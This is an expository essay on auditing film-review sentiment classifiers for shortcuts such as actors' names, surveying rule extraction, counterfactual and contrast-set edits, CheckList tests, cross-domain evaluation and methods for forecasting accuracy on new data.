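People also form rules informally after reading a few explanations. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, tested how reliable such rules are. They used a RoBERTa model with 95.6% accuracy on SST-2 and scored each word with SHAP, an attribution method, scaling the scores to between −1 and 1. In one positive sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for".

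The researchers restated this as rules with three measurable properties. Coverage is the share of all words that a rule applies to. Validity is how often those words' scores fall in the range the rule predicts. Sharpness is high if few words in general have scores in that range, so a vague rule can't do well just by allowing almost any score.

The first rule was that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48. It covered 1.6% of words and held for only 3.1% of them. To make it hold 90% of the time, the researchers had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, and the widened rule means only that very positive words seldom count against a film. The second rule, that words such as "the" and "of" score between −0.05 and 0.05, held 64% of the time.

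Looking at more examples was of limited help. The researchers simulated a reader who starts with these expectations and adjusts them after seeing 30 randomly chosen explanations. The resulting rules held 66% of the time for positive words and 57% for common function words.

Their result for names is directly relevant to film reviews. After seeing positive scores for several directors and actors, they wrote a rule that people's names score positively. When they tested it, they found it more accurate to say that names have small scores, between −0.06 and 0.1, which held for about 91% of them. An auditor who hadn't tested the first rule would have reported a general bias that the model didn't have.

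The corrected rule still doesn't rule out that the model relies on names. About 9% of the name scores fell outside the range, and those could include the score of a director whose name the model uses as a shortcut. More than 70% of all words would also fall within the range, so the rule hardly distinguishes names from other words.

### Why a sensible list can describe an unsound model

J-Miner's IMDB rule disagrees with the model on 63 of the 600 test reviews, and its 16 variables don't explain what the model did on those. A shortcut that affects 2% of reviews could occur only among them, so an auditor who finds nothing objectionable in the 16 variables can't conclude that the model is sound.

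An extracted rule can have near-perfect fidelity and still miss a shortcut in the model. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 1,000 reviews mentioned an actor. The model labelled all 20 as positive, and 18 of them were. Suppose an extracted rule leaves out his name, labels these 20 reviews correctly and matches the model on the other 980. It disagrees with the model only twice, so its fidelity is 99.8%. In the later collection, where 10 of the 20 reviews are negative, its fidelity is still 99.0%, even though the model gets half of the reviews that mention the actor wrong.

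Rare names are also unlikely to make the list. J-Miner's threshold of 3% means that a variable must be on in at least 72 of the 2,400 texts used to build the rule. A name in 0.3% of reviews would occur in about seven. Removing the threshold wouldn't help much, because the ranking favours common variables. If all seven reviews had the same label and the labels were balanced, the gap would be only 0.6 points, far too small for the top 16. Gao and colleagues also prove that adding a variable can raise the best possible fidelity on those texts by at most the share of them in which it's on, so including the name would gain at most 0.3 points. DISCO required a phrase to occur at least 20 times in Movies and 100 times in SST-2. An actor named in 36 reviews would meet the Movies threshold but not the SST-2 one.

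A list can also leave out a feature but include others that stand in for it. *How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead people into trusting a model. This can happen when features that users would object to can be reconstructed from those in the explanation. For instance, a rule that uses "aikido" and the titles of Steven Seagal's films could have much the same effect as one that uses his name.

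None of the three studies tested its rules out of distribution. J-Miner's test texts came from the same datasets as the texts used to build its rules, and Gao and colleagues themselves call the rules "distribution-bounded". DISCO's insertion test uses unusual texts, but builds them from the training data. *EXSUM* built its rules on 300 SST-2 test sentences and evaluated them on the other 1,910.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) notes that interpretability researchers rarely infer a model's rules by predicting its outputs on unseen inputs. *Position* (2026) argues that explanations checked only on the data that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends testing them on shifted data where the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts don't.

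*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed that the concern is justified, though not with sentiment models. The researchers trained small language models to predict the next closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets. They then reduced the numbers that determine a model's attention to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket structures, the simplified version gave nearly the same predictions as the original. On structures absent from the training data, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so an auditor relying on it would have expected errors that the original did not make.

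A different simplification erred in the other direction and would have made the model look somewhat more reliable than it was. It made the model attend to a single position, and the simplified model matched the original closely until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

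Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in code-completion models trained on Java and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were smaller for predictions that could draw on several nearby clues. Predicting sentiment is more like those cases than like matching brackets, so rules extracted from a sentiment classifier might show smaller gaps on new film reviews.

Researchers could test whether a J-Miner rule still matches its model on new data by freezing the rule and running both on reviews from another source. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) already measures, for simpler classifiers, how far fidelity (an explanation's agreement with its model) drops between training data and shifted data. A rule would be most useful to an auditor if it still matched the model after the model's accuracy had fallen, because it would also reproduce the new mistakes.

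## Testing with edited reviews and with reviews from other sources

An auditor can also test a classifier using only its answers, without the training data or the model's internal numbers, so this works on commercial systems too. The auditor either edits reviews and compares the classifier's labels before and after, or collects reviews from another source and counts the classifier's errors.

Some edits should reverse the verdict, such as rewriting a complaint as praise, while others should leave it unchanged, such as swapping a name, a place or a genre word. In the earlier invented example, *spielberg* (weight 1.2) outweighs *boring* (−1.0), so the model labels a review containing both as positive. Replacing Spielberg with an unknown director whose name has no weight changes the label to negative, although the reviewer's opinion is the same. Keeping the name and changing "boring" to "gripping"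 (weight 1.0) raises the score from 0.2 to 2.2, so the model labels both the complaint and the praise as positive.

Either swapping the name or rewriting the verdict exposes the rule, but only the swap requires someone to suspect the name first. Rewriting the verdict leaves the rest of the review unchanged, so it tests all the remaining words together, and a failure doesn't show which of them misled the model.

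### Rewriting the verdict

Kaushik and colleagues paid people to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 IMDB reviews, none of them from the longest fifth of the collection. Some workers made subtle edits. One put "deep" and "realistic" in sarcastic quotation marks, and another changed a fictional world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. There are many ways to reverse a review, so any set of edits covers only some of them.

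The table shows accuracy on 488 original test reviews and on their revised versions. The linear model is a support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, gives each word a weight.

| Training reviews | Linear model: original | Linear model: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
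| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

A linear model trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. Shortcuts could explain this result, but so could real praise that the editor left in place. Suppose a positive review scores 3.0, of which 1.0 comes from phrases that the editor later rewrites. If the new phrases contribute −1.0, the revised review scores 1.0 and the model still labels it positive. The other 2.0 may come from names and genre words, or from compliments that the editor had no need to remove.

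To measure how well the unedited text alone predicted the label, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited phrases from the original training reviews and trained models on the rest. The remaining text was compatible with either verdict, yet the linear model still labelled 57.8% of the original test reviews correctly. BERT labelled 49.2% correctly, no better than chance. Linear models relied on words such as *romantic* and *lives* for positive reviews, and *horror*, *script* and *minutes* for negative ones. The editors did not change these words, so in the combined original and edited data each occurs about equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either.

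For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers edited the same 488 test reviews again. A contrast set is a small group of texts that closely resemble a test example but usually have a different correct label. Each IMDB set had one edited review. In one, "all Park's effort add up to so very little" became "all Park's effort come to fruition". Park's name is in both versions, so a model that judged the review by his name would get one of them wrong.

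BERT got 93.8% of the original reviews right and 84.2% of the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% on a sample of at least 100 pairs, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder to understand. Gardner and colleagues also report that BERT's consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both versions right, was 77.8%. If BERT had never got both versions of a review wrong, its consistency would have been 93.8 + 84.2 − 100, or 78.0%, which is almost exactly the reported figure. So in nearly every pair where BERT made a mistake, it must have given both versions the same label, even though the opinion had been rewritten.

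Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A model that fails one makes mistakes on reviews close to the original, but passing shows only that the model handled the edits someone wrote.

Better language models do almost as well on the workers' edits as on the original reviews. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on original reviews, and it scored 94.1% on the original test reviews and 92.3% on the revised ones. That difference of 1.8 points compares with 5.2 for BERT and 29 for the linear model, each trained on 1,700 original reviews. But the researchers' edits may still be harder than the workers'. BERT scored 84.2% on them, compared with 88.3% on the workers' edits after training on 19,000 reviews.

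A language model can write the edits, which takes much less time than the 70 hours three researchers spent on the IMDB contrast sets. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), a classifier that was right on 93.4% of original IMDB reviews scored 88.8% on edits by GPT-3.5, 92.7% on edits by GPT-4 and 95.4% on edits by GPT-4o. If a stronger model writes clearer reversals, the test becomes easier, so a high score on machine-written edits may be less reassuring than the same score on edits by experts.

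### Swapping what should not matter

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. A tester lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple sentences with known labels, often made from templates such as "I didn't love the food."
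- **Invariance tests** change something irrelevant, such as a name, and require the prediction to stay the same.
- **Directional tests** make a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for instance, shouldn't make it more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, because they compare the model's predictions with each other. Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on tweets addressed to airlines. They counted an invariance test as failed only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

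In November 2019 they ran the tests on paid sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, which had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on that benchmark. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
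| Swap a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Swap a neutral word | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

Swapping neutral words, such as "the" for "our", changed Google's answers slightly more often than the 15.1% for people's names, and the other four systems were also less sensitive to people's names than to neutral words. Much of the effect of changing names was therefore probably general instability. The results for places are more suggestive of a shortcut, because Google and Amazon changed their answers more often for places than for neutral words. An auditor needs this kind of comparison before calling a changed label a shortcut.

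The name test also used ordinary names, such as Sharon and Erin. A model can pass this test and still have a rule about Steven Seagal, because random first names don't reveal what the model learned about a particular actor.

The negation results show that a benchmark can fail to reveal a weakness unrelated to names. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, but it failed most of the templates in which the negation comes at the end. In ordinary sentences, other words often indicate the sentiment, so a model can be right without interpreting the negation.

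CheckList's list of abilities helps people think of more tests, though it can't supply a test that nobody thinks of. A Microsoft team spent about five hours using CheckList on a service the team had already tested extensively, and found many unknown bugs. In a separate experiment, 18 people tested a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given the list and templates tested 7.8 abilities and found 6.2 significant bugs on average, compared with 3.2 abilities and 2.2 bugs for those working unaided.

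### Newer models on similar tests

Nobody appears to have published scores for the leading language models of 2026 on CheckList's sentiment tests or on either set of edited IMDB reviews. The closest evidence comes from successor tests, mostly run on somewhat older models.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 rules of the form "if the input changes this way, the output should change that way". They used 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, covering four tasks, including sentiment on SST-2. On average, 18% of the tests failed, but when Cho and colleagues checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real. If that share held throughout, the true failure rate would be about 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the program behind these tests, reports that the share of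 false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task. A false alarm can occur, for instance, when an automatic edit inserts a supposed synonym that changes the meaning of a sentence, so the model is right to change its answer.

The results on film sentences are clearer. In *FLUKE* (2025), which also edits SST-2 sentences, large language models mostly handled the edits better than fine-tuned models did. Claude 3.5 was an exception, failing many tests that the other large models passed. All the models were weak on negation, and they were easily misled when a word of praise or criticism was added to a sentence that already expressed an opinion. The fine-tuned models in *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) also struggled with negation, despite scoring 91% and 92.4% on SST-2.

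Language models still make errors with negation outside sentiment analysis. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests open and commercial models on questions and their negated versions. The models changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. Naming something that fits a negated question is a different task from judging a review, so these rates don't predict how often the same models would misread "it wasn't awful".

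When a model fails a test, the auditor still has to work out how to repair it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed test of ordinary software leads to a particular place in the code, while the cause of a language model's failure may be somewhere among billions of parameters.

### Film-review models on products, restaurants and tweets

Instead of editing reviews, researchers can test a model on texts that people wrote for other reasons. Kaushik and colleagues tested their film-review models on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Every model in the next table was trained on about 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half original and half revised.

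| Model and training reviews | IMDB originals | Amazon | Yelp | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, original only | 85.1% | 74.7% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Linear model, original and revised | 83.7% | 77.1% | 87.6% | 66.5% |
| BERT, original only | 90.2% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 79.3% |
| BERT, original and revised | 88.5% | 85.1% | 89.4% | 82.9% |

BERT trained only on original reviews lost 10.2 points on Amazon and 10.9 on Twitter. Shortcuts alone do not explain these drops. Product reviews contain words that rarely appear in film reviews, such as "refund", and some words change their meaning. "Predictable" is a complaint about a plot but may be praise for a delivery service. The labels also come from different sources. IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' own scores, but a tweet has no score, so someone else has to judge it.

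These sources are also a poor test of the Spielberg rule. His name hardly ever appears in a review of a blender, so relying on it will rarely cause a model to make mistakes there. New film reviews would be a better test.

RoBERTa-large's results show that explaining a drop in score by the change of subject can be misleading. The model scored 94.1% on IMDB reviews, 94.9% on Yelp and 95.2% on food products, but only 79.4% on SST-2 and 73.0% on tweets. It did about as well on long restaurant reviews as on the film reviews it was trained for, but much worse on SST-2's short texts, which are also about films. Length may therefore matter more than subject here, and so may labelling, since SST-2's labels come from readers instead of the writers.

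An auditor can estimate how much of the drop comes from a harder test by training a second model on the new source. Suppose a film-review model gets 90% on films and 80% on products, and a similar model trained on products gets 88% on products. Then 2 of the 10 points reflect a harder test, and the other 8 come from training on films. The comparison doesn't show how many of those 8 points come from missing vocabulary and how many from rules that no longer work. Lu and Jiang (2023), in *Investigating Cross-Domain Behaviors of BERT in Review Understanding*, made a related comparison using different categories of Amazon products. Models trained on one category did slightly better on it than models trained on several, but worse on the other categories, so a change of product can lower accuracy even within one website.

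### Whether to train on edited reviews

Edited reviews can also serve as training data. In the table above, replacing half of the original reviews with revised ones raised BERT's accuracy on all three outside sources, by 3.6 to 5.1 points, and lowered it by 1.7 points on IMDB reviews. The gains on outside sources are the main evidence for the approach. Of the five kinds of model that Kaushik and colleagues tested, only one got worse on any outside source, losing 0.7 points on Amazon.

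The gains on revised test reviews are less convincing than those on Amazon and Yelp reviews. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, so the workers' editing had left recognisable traces. A model trained on their edits may do well on revised test reviews partly because it has learned their editing habits, but this can't explain gains on reviews the workers didn't edit.

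A fair comparison should also include other ways of adding data, as Bae and colleagues did with RoBERTa-large. One alternative swaps in synonyms and inserts, deletes or reorders words at random. Their own method uses GPT-4o-mini to reverse the sentiment of each review. It then trains RoBERTa-large to represent the review differently from its reversed version but similarly to a copy with unimportant words masked.

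| Training method | IMDB originals | IMDB revised | Yelp | Food products | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 94.1% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| With human edits | 93.2% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| With random word changes | 93.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| With GPT-4o-mini's edits and masking | 93.8% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 92.7% | 85.4% |

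Human edits raised accuracy on SST-2 by more than 9 points, but random word changes, which target no particular rule, did slightly better there and on every other outside source. The SST-2 gain alone therefore doesn't show that the human edits repaired a shortcut. They also made the model worse on Yelp and food product reviews, and had a clear advantage over random changes only on the revised IMDB reviews. The machine-written edits did best overall, though this comparison can't separate the benefit of the edits from that of the extra training step.

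Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why edits can backfire. Suppose a negative review names the director and complains of a dull plot and wooden acting. An editor makes it positive by changing the plot to gripping and adding that the film is wonderful despite the wooden acting. Both "wooden" and the director's name now appear once under each label. The model can't learn from this pair that "wooden" is a real criticism and the name is irrelevant, so training on it reduces the weight of both.

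They analysed a simple linear model with some genuine features and some spurious ones, equally strong overall. When trained on edits, the model learns to ignore the features that the edits leave unchanged, which include the spurious ones and any genuine ones that were not edited. In this set-up, training on edits gives worse results than ordinary training when the edited features carry less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the genuine signal.

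Joshi and He then sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. Training on inserted words gave 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. But it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.8% on pairs where the editor had replaced a word, and from 69.3% to 55.0% where the editor had changed a negation. Training on replaced phrases helped more with other types of edit, probably because that category is so broad. With the total amount of training data fixed, models also did better on a different collection of sentence pairs when the edits were more varied.

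On that other collection, edited pairs helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, the same number of ordinary pairs worked better. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found no generalization benefit from edited pairs on the same task. Editing strengthened an existing shortcut, the link between negation words and contradiction, so the resulting models did worse on pairs where that link did not hold.

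None of these experiments used sentiment data, and the film-review edits are more varied than a set with only one type of edit, but the argument about "wooden" still applies to reviews. Cost also matters more for film reviews than for sentence pairs. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision, while IMDB reviewers label their own reviews for free. It would therefore have been useful to see how a model trained on all 19,000 original reviews did on Amazon and Yelp, but Kaushik and colleagues report results on those sources only for the smaller training sets.

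Less careful edits may even be an advantage. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews without keeping the changes minimal. In some settings, these rewrites improved sentiment models more than human edits did. Looser rewriting changes more of the genuine features, which should help according to Joshi and He's argument. But it may also change names and genre words, and then the original and the rewrite differ in more than opinion.

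### Editing the mistakes

An audit works better with both approaches, because reviews from a new source reveal the model's mistakes and edits to those reviews can help explain them. In the earlier invented example, the model that followed an actor's name made 108 mistakes on the 1,000 later reviews, ten of them on negative reviews that mentioned him. An auditor could replace every person's name in the 108 reviews with an unfamiliar one and run the model again. If the model judges reviews without the actor's name correctly 90% of the time, about nine of the ten would now get the right label. If it has no other rules about names, the other 98 mistakes would remain. The reviews that changed to the right label would all mention the same actor, so the auditor could spot the pattern without having suspected him in advance.

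## Predicting accuracy on new data from an audit

An auditor who has found some of a sentiment model's rules may want to forecast the model's accuracy on reviews from another website. The simplest forecast adds up what each rule stands to lose:

loss = Σ_r c_r × (p_r − q_r).

Here c_r is the rule's coverage, the share of reviews it applies to. Its precision on the benchmark, p_r, is the share of those reviews it labels correctly, and q_r is its precision on the new reviews. The table applies the formula to the earlier rule about the actor whose films got worse and to two more invented rules.

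| Learned rule | Coverage | Precision on benchmark | Precision on new reviews | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor's name means "positive" | 2% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| "Horror" means "negative" | 5% | 70% | 60% | 0.50 |
| A director's name means "positive" | 1% | 80% | 95% | −0.15 |

The total predicted drop is 1.15 percentage points, so a model with 90% accuracy on the benchmark should get 88.85% on the new reviews. The director's rule reduces the total because his films are now doing better.

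### What the simple estimate leaves out

The sum counts a review twice if two rules apply to it. Suppose half of the reviews that mention the actor also contain "horror". The two rules then give opposite labels for 1% of all reviews, and the model's prediction can match only one. Rules like J-Miner's, which combine 16 variables, normally overlap.

The estimate also assumes that each rule applies to the same share of reviews as before. If the actor has become more famous and 6% of the new reviews mention him, his rule lowers accuracy by 2.4 points instead of 0.8. A change of subject can have a larger effect. *Recommendation Chart of Domains for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a study of 20 kinds of review, gives the example of "comfortable", which matters more in clothing reviews than in film reviews. According to *KinGDOM* (2020), a new topic changes both the words people use and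 the sentiment that goes with them, so a rule's coverage and precision can both change.

Models often follow a rule only part of the time. When Eshuijs and colleagues put the "bad" actor's name into positive reviews, GPT-2's accuracy on them fell by 29.8 points. The simple estimate, which assumes the model always follows the rule, would have been a fall of 84.1 points, to zero.

The biggest gap in an audit's prediction may be the reviews that none of the listed rules covers. BERT's accuracy fell by about 10 points when Kaushik and colleagues switched from film reviews to Amazon product reviews, and rules about actors can explain hardly any of that drop.

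An audit identifies the rules, and the benchmark's labels give each rule's coverage and precision on the benchmark. Coverage on new reviews can be measured without labels, by counting names. Only q_r, a rule's precision on the new reviews, requires labels from the new collection or a substitute such as the average rating of the actor's recent films. An error rate on contrast sets can't stand in for q_r, because editors chose what to put in those reviews.

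Labels for one rule take fairly little work to collect, since the auditor can search for reviews that mention the actor. With 100 of them, an estimate of 50% has a typical error of 5 points, which at 2% coverage adds only 0.1 points of error to the forecast. Measuring the model's accuracy directly on 100 random reviews would give a typical error of about 3 points, too large to detect a loss of 0.8 points. But a direct measurement captures losses from every cause, including rules that the audit missed. An auditor who can label several thousand reviews hardly needs the forecast.

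### How far a name moves the score

A better estimate would allow for reviews in which the name has too little influence to change the label. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive how far a shortcut should move a well-trained model's score. They assume that the shortcut and the relevant content are independent given the label. For film reviews, this means that positive reviews that name the actor otherwise resemble positive reviews that don't, and likewise for negative ones. Bayes' rule then gives

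log-odds(content and name) = log-odds(content) + λ,

λ = log [ P(name | positive) / P(name | negative) ].

If a name is nine times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, λ is log 9, or about 2.2. A review whose content alone gives it a 27% chance of being positive has odds of 0.37 to 1. The name multiplies those odds by nine, to 3.33 to 1, so the model predicts a 77% chance. This is correct on the training data, where 77% of reviews with that content and name are positive.

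On a new website, the name might be equally common in positive and negative reviews. The right λ there is 0, but the model still adds 2.2. It therefore labels a review "positive" when the content gives it between a 10% and 50% chance of being positive, even though "negative" would be the better guess. For the 27% review, the model is right 27% of the time instead of 73%. Suppose 10 of every 100 reviews that name the actor fall in this range, with an average chance of 25%. The model then makes about five extra mistakes per 100, compared with 40 in the earlier example, where the name alone decided the label.

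Film reviews don't fully meet the independence assumption. A review of a Steven Seagal film is more likely than most to mention fights, whether the critic liked it or not. If "fights" already lowers the score, a well-trained model subtracts less for his name, so calculating λ from word counts would overstate the name's effect.

The formula also fails for a name that appears with only one label, as the planted actors' names did, because λ is then infinite. Matton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every shortcut value occurs with both labels.

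### Measuring the shift without labels

An auditor can measure the effect directly by scoring the same review with two different names and subtracting one score from the other. The rest of the review is unchanged, so its contribution cancels, leaving the difference between the two values of λ. Matton and colleagues average this difference over a batch of unlabelled texts. The table shows the calculation for three invented reviews.

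| | Log-odds with Morgan Freeman | Log-odds with Adam Sandler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Review 2 | 1.4 | −1.6 | 3.0 |
| Review 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3.0 |

Only the second review changes its label. In general, a review changes label if it scores between 0 and 3.0 with Freeman's name. The difference of 3.0 could mean that Freeman's name adds 1.5 and Sandler's subtracts 1.5, or that Freeman's adds 3.0 and Sandler's has no effect. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs a name that the model treats as neutral, such as an invented actor's.

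If the assumptions hold, the difference should be the same in every review. An auditor can check this without labels, and wide variation would suggest that a single λ doesn't describe how the model uses the name.

Even then, the swaps put an upper limit on the mistakes the actor's name can cause. If replacing his name with a neutral one flips 5 of every 100 reviews that mention him, then his name can't be causing more than 5 mistakes per 100. If 2% of all reviews mention him, that is at most 0.1 points of overall accuracy. The limit applies to the new collection if the auditor makes the swaps in reviews from that collection, and it needs no assumption about how the actor's films are doing. It covers only his name, not the model's other rules.

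### Averaging over the swaps

The same swaps can correct the model's answers while it is in use, without retraining it. Matton and colleagues score several versions of each text, one for each value of the shortcut, and take a weighted average of the probabilities.

Suppose there are two names, with λ values of 2.2 and −2.2. For the review whose content gives it a 27% chance of being positive, the model returns 77% with the first name and 4% with the second. The plain average is about 40%, so the label is right but the probability is too high. The ideal weights are the chances of seeing each name with that content in the training data. If 90% of the positive training reviews and 10% of the negative ones have the first name, and the rest have the second, those weights are 0.316 and 0.684, and the weighted average is exactly 27%.

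Calculating the ideal weights requires the training data, so Matton and colleagues instead estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to each version of the text. If simple checks suggest that the estimates are unreliable, their method uses equal weights. They prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights still rank texts in the best possible order, although the resulting probabilities may be wrong.

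Their experiments don't include sentiment. In one task, six small open language models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The shortcut was an opinion added by the user, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other task, the models used biographies to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, and the shortcut was gender. The researchers trained the models on data in which the shortcut was strongly linked to the label. For example, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men.

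They then tested the models on data with the same link, no link or the opposite link. The next table shows the AUC, which measures how well the models' scores separated the two classes (an AUC of 0.5 is guessing). These models had learned to predict the whole training text as well as the label.

| | Maths: same link | Maths: no link | Maths: opposite link | Jobs: same link | Jobs: no link | Jobs: opposite link |
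|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Estimated weights, with fallback | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| Trained on data with no link | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

The first row shows that an auditor could measure the models' reliance on the user's opinion perfectly and still not know which score to expect. In the maths task, the models and solutions stayed the same and only the pairing of opinions with solutions changed, yet the uncorrected AUC ranged from 0.961 to 0.062.

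The correction makes performance more predictable but lowers it when the link still holds. On maths problems with the same link as in training, AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.725. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee accurate labels. With the link reversed, equal weights gave an AUC of 0.700 on maths, but only 51.9% of the labels were right.

The models relied on the user's opinion even without the special training. When the researchers simply asked them to grade solutions, AUC was 0.113 with the link reversed. Equal weights raised it to 0.609.

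For film reviews, the method would need a list of suspect names and a tool that replaces them without changing anything else. Replacing "Spielberg" is easy, but the review may also mention *Jaws*, which would still identify him. Estimating the weights also requires the probabilities the model gives to its input words, which providers of commercial models don't always release.

### Forecasting which feature a model will follow

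So far the auditor has known which rule the model learned. In 2026, a researcher tested whether one could predict the rule before training, when two features fit the training data equally well. In one test, the researcher trained a language model to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then gave it Spanish prose and English code. The model's answers showed whether it had learned to use the language or the presence of code.

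The experiments covered 37 features, including formality, emotional tone and a planted word. They formed 663 workable pairs, and the researcher trained on each pair in both possible combinations, which made 1,326 contests. Each feature then received a single number, its strength, chosen so that

log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

This works like a chess rating. If language has a strength of 9 and code has a strength of 4 (invented numbers), the model should favour language by 5 in log-odds, or about 99% to 1%.

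To test the forecasts, the researcher left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted the winner of the one left out. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs when the whole model was fine-tuned, and for 96.5% with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal numbers. The strengths from fine-tuning were only weakly related to those from probes, so an auditor can't use a quick probe to forecast what fine-tuning will do.

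These results are hard to apply to an actor's name. In the main experiments, the two features always occurred together, while a real actor's name appears in some bad reviews as well as good ones. Such counterexamples can weaken a strong feature, and in these experiments their number mattered more than their share of the data. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuned models gave the same answer to almost everything. The ranking also became less reliable with six features at once, and a film review has far more than six. Even a correct prediction of which feature the model would rely on wouldn't give its accuracy on a new website.

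An AI system carried out much of the work behind these results, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall account. The biggest worry is the data, because language models wrote and labelled most of the passages and the author only spot-checked them.

### Forecasts that need no rules

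Other methods predict accuracy from unlabelled new texts without identifying any rules. They all depend on assumptions about how the data have changed, and *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the task is impossible without such assumptions.

One common assumption is covariate shift, which means that the mix of texts changes but a given text keeps the same chance of being positive. Under this assumption, the auditor can reweight the mistakes on the benchmark:

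error on new data = average over the benchmark of [ P_new(text) / P_old(text) ] × mistake,

where "mistake" is 1 if the model got the text wrong and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the benchmark had two negative reviews that mentioned the actor, and the model got both wrong. The new collection has ten, so each of the two counts five times and the forecast is ten mistakes, which is correct. But the auditor would have to work out from unlabelled text that such reviews had become five times as common, with only two examples to go on. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which deals with images, also assumes covariate shift.

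A simpler forecast averages the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the label it chooses. If a model is 90% confident on average and its probabilities are accurate, it should be right 90% of the time. A misleading name makes those probabilities inaccurate. The model is 77% confident that the review in the λ example is positive, but on the new website it would be right about such reviews only 27% of the time.

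*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes how, on many common tests, models' accuracy on new data is close to a straight-line function of their accuracy on the benchmark. If models with 85% and 95% on the benchmark get 78% and 86% on the new data, a model with 90% on the benchmark should get about 82%.

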